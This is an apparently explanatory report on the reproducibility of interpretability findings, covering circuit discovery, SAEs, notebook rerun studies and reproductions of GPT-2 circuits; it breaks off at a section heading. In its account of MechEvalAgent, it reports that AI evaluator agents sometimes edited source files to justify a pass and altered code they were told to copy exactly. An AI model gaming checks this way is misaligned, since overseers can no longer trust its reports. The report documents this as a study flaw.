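# How reproducible are interpretability findings about neural network internals?

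## What an interpretability finding claims, and what it means to repeat it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that govern those steps. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting computation and usually cannot work it out by reading the weights. For each input, the layers also produce intermediate numbers called activations, which most interpretability research studies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: taking it apart, describing what each part does, and testing the description.

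An interpretability finding is a claim about what some internal part of a trained network represents or does. Researchers hope to use such findings to monitor and correct AI systems. A company might also cite them in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that such a filing has little value unless another analyst using the same tool on the same system would produce a compatible account.

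### Probes, features and circuits

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. In every layer, attention heads move information between positions, a block of neurons transforms the information at each position, and both add their output to the residual stream.

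The most modest claim is that a layer's activations contain some piece of information, such as the length of the input sentence. To test this, a researcher feeds the network many sentences, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the length from the activations alone. Early targets included sentence length, syntactic categories and semantic roles, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

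A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one concept. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a language model refuses a request. Their evidence came from steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction *v* to the activations *h* to get *h* + *αv* and observing the output. The model refuses or complies depending on the sign of *α*. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot give, but Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works may be only part of how the model represents refusal, and that the model may also represent it elsewhere.

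Steering needs a candidate direction to start from. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply candidates in bulk. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations *h* as a much longer list *z*, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds *h* from *z* using a learned dictionary *D* of directions. In its standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous entries in *z*. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by reading the passages on which it is most active. The name can fail at the edges. A feature for "starts with S" may stay silent on the word "short" because a separate feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE that imitates what a layer computes, from input to output. A cross-layer transcoder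 does this with features that write to several later layers.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to work together to carry out one behaviour. The textbook example is induction. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to predict C, because C followed B the last time. In a two-layer transformer with only attention heads, two heads are enough to do this. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the second B, the later head attends to the position with that mark and raises the score of C.

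Ablation tests this account by removing a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with an average or a value from another input. If the model stops predicting C without the later head, that head was necessary. The converse test ablates everything outside the circuit. If the model still predicts C, the circuit is sufficient. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output matches the whole network's. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient, and Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Later components can partly compensate for an ablated head, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the head was doing nothing.

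Activation patching is a finer instrument. Run the model on A B C A B, then on a corrupted version, A D C A B, in which the first B is gone. Take the earlier head's output from the corrupted run, insert it into the clean run, and see how far the score of C falls. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a component *e* as

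*S*(*e*) = *Y*(*x*, *M*ₑ(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*ₑ(*x*))

Here *x* is the clean input, *x*′ the corrupted one, *M*ₑ the component's value and *Y* the output score. Many studies do the reverse and restore a clean value inside a corrupted run, as in the definition in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). So two papers that both report "patching" results may have run different experiments.

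GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research studies, has 32,491 connections, or edges, by Mahale's count. Checking them by hand is impractical, so automated methods score them all. ACDC patches edges one at a time, while edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement EAP-IG estimate every score at once from gradients. The method then averages the scores over a sample of prompts and keeps the top edges. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that depends on the sample and the settings as well as on the network. Even when they computed the scores exactly, an edge's score varied widely from prompt to prompt.

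### Measuring the overlap

Two runs rarely return identical circuits, so researchers usually measure their similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two 20-edge circuits share 10 edges, they contain 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 different edges in total, so the index is 10/30, or about 0.33. This may seem low, given that each circuit shares half its edges with the other.

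What counts as low depends on chance, and chance depends on size. Suppose two circuits of *k* edges each come at random from *E* possible edges. Any edge in one has a probability *k*/*E* of being in the other, so on average they share *k*²/*E* edges, which gives an expected index of about

*k* / (2*E* − *k*)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods*, prove the general form of this result for sets filled independently, though their data concern which species live in the same places. In GPT-2 small, chance overlap is 0.0003 for circuits of 20 edges, 0.003 for 200, 0.008 for 500 and 0.18 for 10,000. The unit of description matters just as much. An index of 0.33 is about a thousand times the chance level for two 20-edge circuits, but between four and five times the chance level for two sets of 20 attention heads drawn from the model's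 144.

The index is also low when two circuits differ greatly in size. A 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 5,000-edge circuit scores only 0.002. This affects Mahale's own headline figure, a median overlap of 4% between circuits found under different settings. His circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and nearly a quarter of the pairs compared a 10-edge circuit with one of 5,000 or more, so those pairs could not have scored above 0.002 whatever the network was doing.

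Features are directions, so researchers compare them by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. To compare two SAE dictionaries, researchers compute the cosine for every pair of features, one from each dictionary, match the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and count the matches above some cut-off. This count must also be compared with what chance would produce, because the best match among many thousands of random candidates will have a higher cosine than a typical random pair.

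### Six ways to repeat a finding

Anyone repeating a finding has to decide what to keep fixed. They can rerun the original code, keep the network but resample the inputs or vary the analysis settings, retrain the tool (such as a probe or an SAE), retrain the network, reimplement the experiment with new code, or try another model.

A rerun uses the original code, data, model and seed. The seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as starting weights and the order of the data. Often the program crashes. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests an automated evaluator of interpretability research, lists missing packages and mismatched array shapes among the causes. A crash is evidence about the software's upkeep, not about the network. When the code does run, the results may still differ, and a change of hardware can be enough to cause this. *Right Answer, Wrong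 Mechanism* (2026) reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different graphics processor. Several detection scores, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, shifted by up to 0.21, so the paper reports such results only as averages over many configurations. An exact match is weaker support than it looks, because a rerun repeats the original's bugs.

Resampling changes the evidence while keeping the network fixed. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. Separately, they varied settings such as the averaging rule and the kind of replacement value. Circuits changed substantially under nearly every variation. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of prompts and settings on one task in GPT-2 small, taking each choice from a published implementation. Of these combinations, 7,561 yielded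 a circuit. In the most common description, at 41%, the behaviour was mainly in the early layers, and in the second most common, at 28%, it was in the late layers. When circuits vary this much with prompts and settings, the published circuit is partly a product of the analyst's choices.

A network may have a stable mechanism even when the circuits found in it vary. New prompts may give the network a different task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. It also found that a less noisy way of scoring edges gave circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method. Different sets of edges may also do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from three discovery methods overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.60, yet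 circuits found on one band of inputs were not reliably better on that band than on others. Mahale, however, tested whether his own circuits did the same job and found that their agreement in function was barely above chance. A low Jaccard index is consistent with all of these cases, so distinguishing them requires running the circuits and comparing what they do. Even then, several incompatible explanations may fit all the evidence equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability.

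Retraining the tool from a new seed also doesn't change the network, so any change in the result comes from the tool. For a simple linear probe, the seed usually matters less than the choice of training examples. SAEs are more sensitive to the seed. According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features survive a change of seed. A feature that vanishes was not the one correct unit of description, but the information it captured may still be there in another form. For example, rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees within their plane gives a new pair that describes the same plane, though no direction in one pair has a cosine above 0.71 with any in the other. Something similar seems to happen in practice, since *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work in which the features that rarely matched across seeds lay in subspaces that did recur.

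Retraining produces a different network, in which "the third head in layer 5" may have no counterpart in the same position. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites a case in which the heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of a word sat in different layers depending on the seed. A finding that disappears after retraining can still be true of the original network, but it no longer describes what this design and training data generally produce. Whether a finding holds more generally often depends on the level at which it is described. Hu and colleagues note studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

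Reimplementation rebuilds the experiment from its description. It can expose a bug that every rerun would repeat, but when the results disagree, the error may be in the old code, the new code or a description that left something out. Such omissions are common. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried to repeat a published result about how a model plans rhymes, had to reverse-engineer the steering strengths because the original did not report them. Barba (2018) recounts in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* that the statistician David Donoho and colleagues argued in 2009 that such a disagreement can be resolved only if both sides have kept their code and data and can compare them in detail.

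Trying another model tests how far a finding extends. A negative result is hard to interpret, since the second model may be too small to have the ability at all, or the tools available for it may be worse. A positive result can still leave the mechanism unconfirmed. On open models, *Planning or Improvisation?* reproduced the shape of the original's curve for the intervention's effect but could not find the internal features that were supposed to explain it.

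### "Reproducible" and "replicable"

Other sciences have names for some of these distinctions, but the names conflict. From the early 1990s, following the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, "reproducible" research in computing meant that others could run the same code on the same data and get the same result. "Replication" later came to mean a new study with new data. Barba traces a direct swap of the two words to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016 and then reversed itself, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) follows the older usage. Usage is still not settled. For example, *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (2025) defines reproducibility as agreement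 with the results of replication studies.

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, avoid confusion over terms by specifying what is reproduced. Plesser (2018) summarizes their terms in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*. Methods reproducibility means that others have enough detail and data to repeat the procedure exactly, which in computing means rerunning it. Results reproducibility means getting the same results from an independent study that follows the original as closely as possible. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, include reimplementation in this category. Inferential reproducibility means reaching the same conclusion from a new study or a reanalysis of the original. It can fail even when all the numbers are correct. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed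 studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, until a third showed that each was partly right.

The rest of this report uses "rerun" and "reimplementation" as defined above, describes other kinds of repetition by what they change, and uses "reproducible" as a general term for a finding that recurs. It also distinguishes three outcomes that are often all called "failure": the code did not run, the result was different, or nobody recovered the finding in another network.

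## Running the published code again: notebooks and interpretability repositories

Rerunning the published code is the easiest way to repeat a finding, because the code, data and model stay the same. Most measurements of how often reruns succeed come from outside interpretability and concern Jupyter notebooks. These files store code, explanatory text and the code's output, so a program can rerun a notebook and compare the new output with the original.

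### How often notebooks run

In 2023, Samuel and Mietchen reran notebooks linked to biomedical papers. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, for papers that mention both Jupyter and the code-hosting site GitHub, and downloaded 27,271 notebooks, of which 22,578 were in Python. Their program tried to set up the necessary software for 15,817 of these and succeeded for 10,388. It then ran those from top to bottom. Only 1,203 finished without an error, and 879 of them gave the same output as the saved original.

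The success rate depends on which notebooks go into the denominator:

| Notebooks counted | Number | Share with identical output |
|---|---|---|
| All downloaded | 27,271 | 3.2% |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 3.9% |
| Selected for a rerun | 15,817 | 5.6% |
| Software installed | 10,388 | 8.5% |
| Ran without error | 1,203 | 73.1% |

The 3%, 8% and 73% figures can describe the same data because they measure success among different sets of notebooks. In the 3% figure, thousands of notebooks that the program never tried to run count as failures, including 891 written in R. The 8% figure is the success rate for a reader who has already installed the software. The 73% figure is how often the output matches when the code runs.

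The middle row is also somewhat uncertain. Samuel and Mietchen write in their abstract that all 15,817 notebooks declared their dependencies, meaning the software packages they need. In the body of the paper, they count only 11,818 notebooks in repositories with such a declaration and explain that the rest ran in a standard scientific Python installation.

Declaring dependencies seems to matter a great deal. Only one of the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different output came with a standard dependency file, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that matched. So a notebook that declared its packages and ran without error almost always matched, probably because a rerun without a declaration uses whatever package versions are in the default installation. Age may explain part of the pattern, though, since 85% of the notebooks with different output used Python 2.7 or 3.6, while 93% of those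 with identical output used versions 3.7 to 3.9. The comparison also counted changes in the numbering of code cells as differences, so "different" output need not mean a different scientific result.

General-purpose notebooks that finished running were less likely than biomedical ones to give the same results. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pimentel and colleagues ran more than 800,000 notebooks from GitHub, of which 24% finished and 4% gave the same results. That is about one in six of the notebooks that finished, compared with nearly three in four in the biomedical sample. The two projects selected and ran their notebooks differently, so the gap is weak evidence on whether biomedical researchers are more careful.

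An automated rerun that stops at the first error gives a lower bound on how many notebooks a patient person could get to run. Samuel and Mietchen note that many of the problems they logged are easy to fix by hand, but doing so for thousands of notebooks was impractical. Attempts by hand have not gone much better, however. Schröder, Krüger and Spors (2019), in *Reproducible Research is more than Publishing Research Artefacts*, took 22 notebooks from five papers published in 2018 and allowed up to three hours per paper to rebuild the software environment. They succeeded for nine notebooks. Five of the nine ran to the end and three matched the published output, although one of the three contained only function definitions. The result depends heavily on a single repository, which contained half of the 22 notebooks and whose environment would not build.

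Kashiwa and colleagues sampled notebooks from papers that the journal *Nature* published in 2024, taking one per repository to avoid this problem. They spent up to an hour on each error unrelated to the software environment. Two of 19 notebooks reproduced fully, 15 did not, and two remained undecided because the dataset was too large to search or the script was still running when time ran out. Two in 19 is 11%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 33%.

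### Why reruns fail, and attempts at automatic repair

Missing software is the most visible cause of failure. Of the 9,100 notebooks that stopped with an error in Samuel and Mietchen's study, 72% could not find or load a package. Another 14% could not find or open a file, and 4% used an undefined variable. A further 5,429 notebooks were never run because their declared packages would not install. Samuel and Mietchen suspect that the packages' own dependencies caused this.

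These shares probably understate the problem of missing data. The program recorded only the first error in each notebook, and notebooks usually load their packages at the top, so a missing package hides a missing file further down. After Kashiwa and colleagues repaired many package problems, 11 of their 15 failures came from missing data files. In Schröder and colleagues' sample, four notebooks failed despite a working environment, three of them for lack of data. Package problems are tedious but often fixable, whereas only the original researchers can help when data are missing.

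When a notebook runs but gives different output, the cause is usually random numbers without a fixed seed, data that have changed online, newer package versions or the order in which the cells were run. A notebook's author can run its cells in any order, or run one cell several times, and save output that running the notebook from top to bottom will not produce.

Several groups now use language models to repair old notebooks, with different standards for success. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to find the current name of a package that won't install, and that generates synthetic data to replace missing files. This gets code running, which is its stated aim, but output computed from synthetic data cannot confirm a published result. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering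 Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) applies a stricter standard to notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. It accepts a repair only if the notebook runs to the end and its score comes close to the one originally reported. This test relies on the competition score. A script that returns a circuit has no comparable external score, so a repair could change the finding without anyone noticing.

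Hossain, Koop and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks*, propose scoring reproduced results from 0 to 1 instead of judging them identical or different. If a numerical array has the same shape as the original, its score is the share of entries that match, and decimal numbers match if they differ by no more than about one hundred-millionth. A graded score suits interpretability, where a result is often a long list of scores or components, but the tolerance would have to be looser. For values near 1, this tolerance is smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use.

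### An automated audit of interpretability research

None of these studies reports a separate rerun rate for interpretability notebooks, and the biomedical rates apply to them only partly. Interpretability code should have the same package failures, since it also depends on Python libraries that change quickly. Missing data may be less of a problem, because many experiments use public models and prompts that a short script can generate, but hardware is probably a bigger one. Samuel and Mietchen did not adjust for code that needs a graphics processor, and Kashiwa and colleagues excluded repositories that required special hardware.

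The closest thing to a survey of interpretability code is *The Story is Not the Science*, from February 2026. It introduces MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and applies it to 30 research projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to repeat a known result, such as the mechanism by which GPT-2 completes acronyms. In another ten, an AI agent had explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Humans wrote only the remaining ten, the public repositories of research papers.

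For each project, MechEvalAgent starts from the research plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. The evaluation then proceeds in steps:

1. An agent checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report includes measures of uncertainty.
2. An agent runs the code block by block and marks each block for errors, faulty logic, duplication and irrelevance to the project's goal.
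3. An agent in a fresh session, without access to the report, repeats the experiment from the plan and the code.
4. Another agent compares the new results with the old ones. Numbers must agree to within 5%, and the conclusions must be consistent.
5. An agent tests whether the finding holds for a new input and on a new model, with up to three attempts to find suitable ones.

Every check is pass or fail. The whole evaluation ran three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs.

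More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and the checks in step 2 failed 60% of the time on average. Two of the four checks behind that average concern duplicated and irrelevant code, so a repository that runs perfectly can still fail them, and the 60% is not the share of code that did not run. Human-written repositories did only slightly better overall, passing 78.9% of all checks, against 75.0% for the AI agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended projects.

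Requiring all three runs to pass also inflates the failure rate. If an evaluator wrongly fails a sound project 10% of the time, independently in each run, the chance of at least one wrong failure in three runs is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. When the researchers took a majority vote instead, pass rates rose, and agreement with human judges increased from just over 80% to 89.4%.

Individual cases are more informative than these averages. A repository on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for two analyses in its paper, one using probes and one testing resistance to attacks. A repository on how models track characters' beliefs had a notebook that would not open because its file lacked closing brackets. Both would count as "did not run", but anyone can add the brackets, while the missing analyses would have to be reimplemented. In one of the AI-written projects, the code ran, but its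 output contradicted the report's claim that the supposed circuit was important, because ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

The human judges found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. Some of its extra findings corrected the judges. In a project on uncertainty, a judge criticised an unexplained switch to GPT-2 Medium, but MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only after a loading failure. In another project, a judge noticed that the report presented one neuron's effect as an average over several tasks when it came from translation alone, an error MechEvalAgent missed. Being able to run the code mattered a great deal, as versions of the evaluator that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the judges about 45% of the time.

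The comparison has weaknesses. Three of the paper's own authors served as judges, one per project, and they also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's output. Agreement on what counts as duplicated code was only 30–40%, so some of the reported problems are matters of taste. The AI agents also made errors by being too lenient. In early runs they sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, and later they occasionally altered code they had been told to copy exactly.

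Rerunning published code can miss a mismatch between the code and the report. In the acronym project, an AI agent identified a circuit in GPT-2 and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well the circuit worked. The human judge found nothing wrong, but when MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it found an overlapping circuit with a correlation of 0.72. The discrepancy appeared in all three runs. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset.

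Rerunning the original script would have repeated the limit of 20 examples and presumably returned 0.66. The problem appeared only because the second agent worked from the description. The difference between the two results is not alarming. If this is an ordinary correlation across examples, the 95% confidence interval with 20 of them is roughly 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The real fault is the undisclosed choice of data, and reporting an error bar would have made the two numbers easy to reconcile.

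### One reproduction by hand

Human reproductions take longer but can investigate a problem in more depth. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) re-examined a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues, who had studied what happens inside a model when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", from memory, or copy "Google" from the prompt.

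The published code did not work as it stood. It was spread over several branches of the repository, many scripts needed substantial changes, and some coding errors produced results that did not match the paper. The team gathered the code into one place, fixed the errors, rewrote the plotting scripts, and then reran the repaired code. The final results took 57 hours of computing time, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5.

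The data also did not match their description. Ortu and colleagues had stated that they kept only prompts that the model completed with the correct fact when the contradicting sentence was absent. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met this condition. For Pythia 6.9B, a larger open model, 9,137 did. The team pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

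They then repeated two kinds of measurement. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally uses at the end to turn activations into token scores, known as logits. This shows how strongly each layer already favours "Apple" or "Google". By splitting the scores among components, the team could also calculate, for each block,

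Δ = (score added to "Google") − (score added to "Apple")

A positive Δ means the block favours copying. In GPT-2 small, Δ peaked at about 1.3 for attention blocks and about 0.7 for the blocks of neurons, which matched the original claim that attention affects the outcome more. The team also confirmed that a few heads in the later layers matter most, and that the heads favouring the fact work mainly by suppressing the copied word.

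For the second measurement, the researchers multiplied the attention from the last token to the false answer by five in two heads of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11). Ortu and colleagues had reported that this raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. On the cleaned data, the share rose from 5% to 46%. The central result therefore held with the repaired code and without many of the original prompts.

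The new measurements agreed with the original ones, but they did not support Ortu and colleagues' claim that the factual information sits at the position of the subject, here "iPhone". For Pythia, neither set of measurements shows this. GPT-2 small does show the pattern, but the choice of prompts seems to produce it. Over half the prompts concerned cars or electronics, and most of those asked which company made a product whose name begins with the company's name, such as "Honda Aviator", so the subject already contained the answer. On prompts about arts and entertainment, which rarely reveal the answer, neither answer scored strongly at the subject position.

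The intervention's effect also depended on the prompts. It made factual answers the majority in only three subject areas, all related to cars, computers or the internet. Changing the prompt could have as large an effect as the intervention. When the team turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time with no intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the team found only one head that strongly promoted copying. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most promoted the factual answer, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the computation is more spread out in that model or the logit lens fails to detect the specialised heads.

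The code needed repair, but the main numbers for the original two models came out close to the published ones. The finding about particular heads applies to a narrower range of prompts than the original paper implied, so the outcome is hard to classify as "reproduced" or "not reproduced". The two heads in GPT-2 small may still have a wider role, since they also appear in the published circuit for a different task in the same model, where they lower the score of the correct name.

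### When the same model gives different numbers

Even when the code runs and the data are right, two programs can compute slightly different activations from the same weights. One reason is that a neural network adds many numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which a program adds them. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 2,048 are spaced two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and the total is then 2,050.

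Interpretability tools are another source of differences. TransformerLens, the library behind the Competition of Mechanisms experiments, rebuilds each model's architecture in its own code so that researchers can access every component under a consistent name. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, warns that the rebuilt version may differ subtly from the original but does not measure by how much. Another library, NNsight, uses the original code from Hugging Face, the company whose software and website distribute most open models. This avoids the mismatch, but any change Hugging Face makes to its code can affect experiments.

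One such change caused what Dumas calls silent bugs in many experiments. Starting with version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations directly instead of inside a list-like container. Code for the old format typically took the first element of the container. With the new format, the same code can select the activations for the first prompt in a batch and drop the rest. The program may still run and print a plausible number, so this error, unlike a missing package, can end up in a paper.

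Dumas wrote nnterp to reduce both risks. It gives the components of the original Hugging Face models a common set of names. Whenever it loads a model, it tests that activations have the expected dimensions, that attention weights add up to one and that an intervention changes the output. These tests caught the version 4.54 problem on the day it appeared. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, so subtler errors may get through.

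It is unclear how much numerical differences matter for interpretability, but there is evidence from ordinary benchmarks. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware with five inference engines, programs for running language models efficiently, and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's own code. They always took the most probable next token, to remove deliberate randomness. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the software. That was the largest gap, and another model's accuracy on the same problems varied by only 0.09 percentage points. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that vary between engines.

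These figures probably overstate the danger for most interpretability experiments. In a long answer, one changed token alters everything after it, whereas activation patching usually measures the scores for a single next token. Most engines differed from the reference by less than 0.01 in the top token's log probability on the stretches of text where the two still agreed. The risk is greater for steering experiments that evaluate whole generated answers. It is also greater for methods that keep only the top-scoring edges, because a tiny change can move an edge across the cut-off. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* found that some interpretability results shifted after a change of graphics processor.

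Errors can also enter when researchers pass results from one library to another. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that combines the usual operations, from recording activations to patching and evaluation, in a single pipeline. Each step specifies what it needs and produces, and each component has a standard address, so "layer 10, head 7" refers to the same head throughout. MURANO uses nnterp to load its models.

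As a test, Bayat Makou and colleagues rebuilt an experiment by Marks and Tegmark on a direction that separates true from false statements in the model LLaMA-2-13B. Adding the direction to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between true and false statements, compared with 0.85 in the original, and subtracting it from true statements closed 0.98, compared with 0.97. The accuracy of the accompanying probes differed more, by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons. Because this was a reimplementation, different software is only one possible reason for the differences, and the team did not isolate the cause.

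MURANO can stop a pipeline when a step's required input is missing or has the wrong type, but it cannot check whether the input is the right one for the experiment. The acronym project's limit of 20 examples would pass both MURANO's checks and nnterp's, because a shorter list of prompts is still a valid list.

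## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The two heads that Dotsinski and colleagues boosted in GPT-2 small also belong to the most studied circuit in any language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used that circuit to explain how the model completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct indirect object, "Mary". Several teams have since retested the circuit on the same model weights, so any disagreement must come from the prompts, the methods or the analysts' choices.

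### How the circuit works

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary", and was positive 99.3% of the time.

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. The heads fall into seven classes:

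| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
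| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching. This form of activation patching replaces a head's output along one route through the network and leaves its other routes unchanged. The replacement values came from prompts with three different names, so that no name occurred twice. They first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the output and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that determine where the name movers attend, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued towards the input.

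To test whether name movers copy whatever they attend to, the researchers fed names through them. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the patch carried the wrong position for the first "John", the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore transmit mainly the position of the repeated name rather than its identity.

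The account has gaps. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The circuit also contains no blocks of neurons. Every experiment left them intact, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer.

### The original tests and a change of prompts

Wang and colleagues applied three tests to the circuit. The faithfulness test compares the full model's average logit difference, *F*(*M*), with the circuit's, *F*(*C*), measured with all other heads ablated. The two differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

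The test of completeness looks for important heads that the circuit leaves out. Removing any set of heads *K* should affect the circuit and the full model about equally, so the gap

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

should be small. If the model has a spare mechanism outside the circuit, it will cope with the loss of *K* better than the circuit does. The gap was small when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. However, a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is most of the model's original score.

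The minimality test checks that every head contributes. Removing each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though for some heads this was true only after the researchers had removed others. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit but clearly less complete, so a high faithfulness score did not show that they had found all the relevant heads.

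The faithfulness score itself replicated well. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) measured it at 89.5% on 200 newly generated prompts in the original format.

They then inserted the sentence "Mary was happy" into the middle of each prompt. Both names now occur twice, so the three-step procedure should discard both and have nothing to output. The full model still gave "Mary" the higher logit, though the logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12. The circuit's logit difference was larger than the model's, at 2.72. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, the circuit scored 3.17 and the model 1.23, which makes the circuit's faithfulness 259%.

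Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the ablation. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token heads take their input only from the second "John", so the ablation removes every signal that "Mary" is also a duplicate. This supplies the right answer, so the circuit's high score does not reflect how the full model works.

When they repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads and only added 10 connections from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. The original circuit had 110 connections, so its Jaccard index with the new ones is 110/120 (0.92) and 110/130 (0.85). The new circuits had a faithfulness of 77% and 78%. The list of heads thus generalized to the new prompts better than the three-step procedure, which cannot explain how the model chooses between two repeated names.

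### What a faithfulness score depends on

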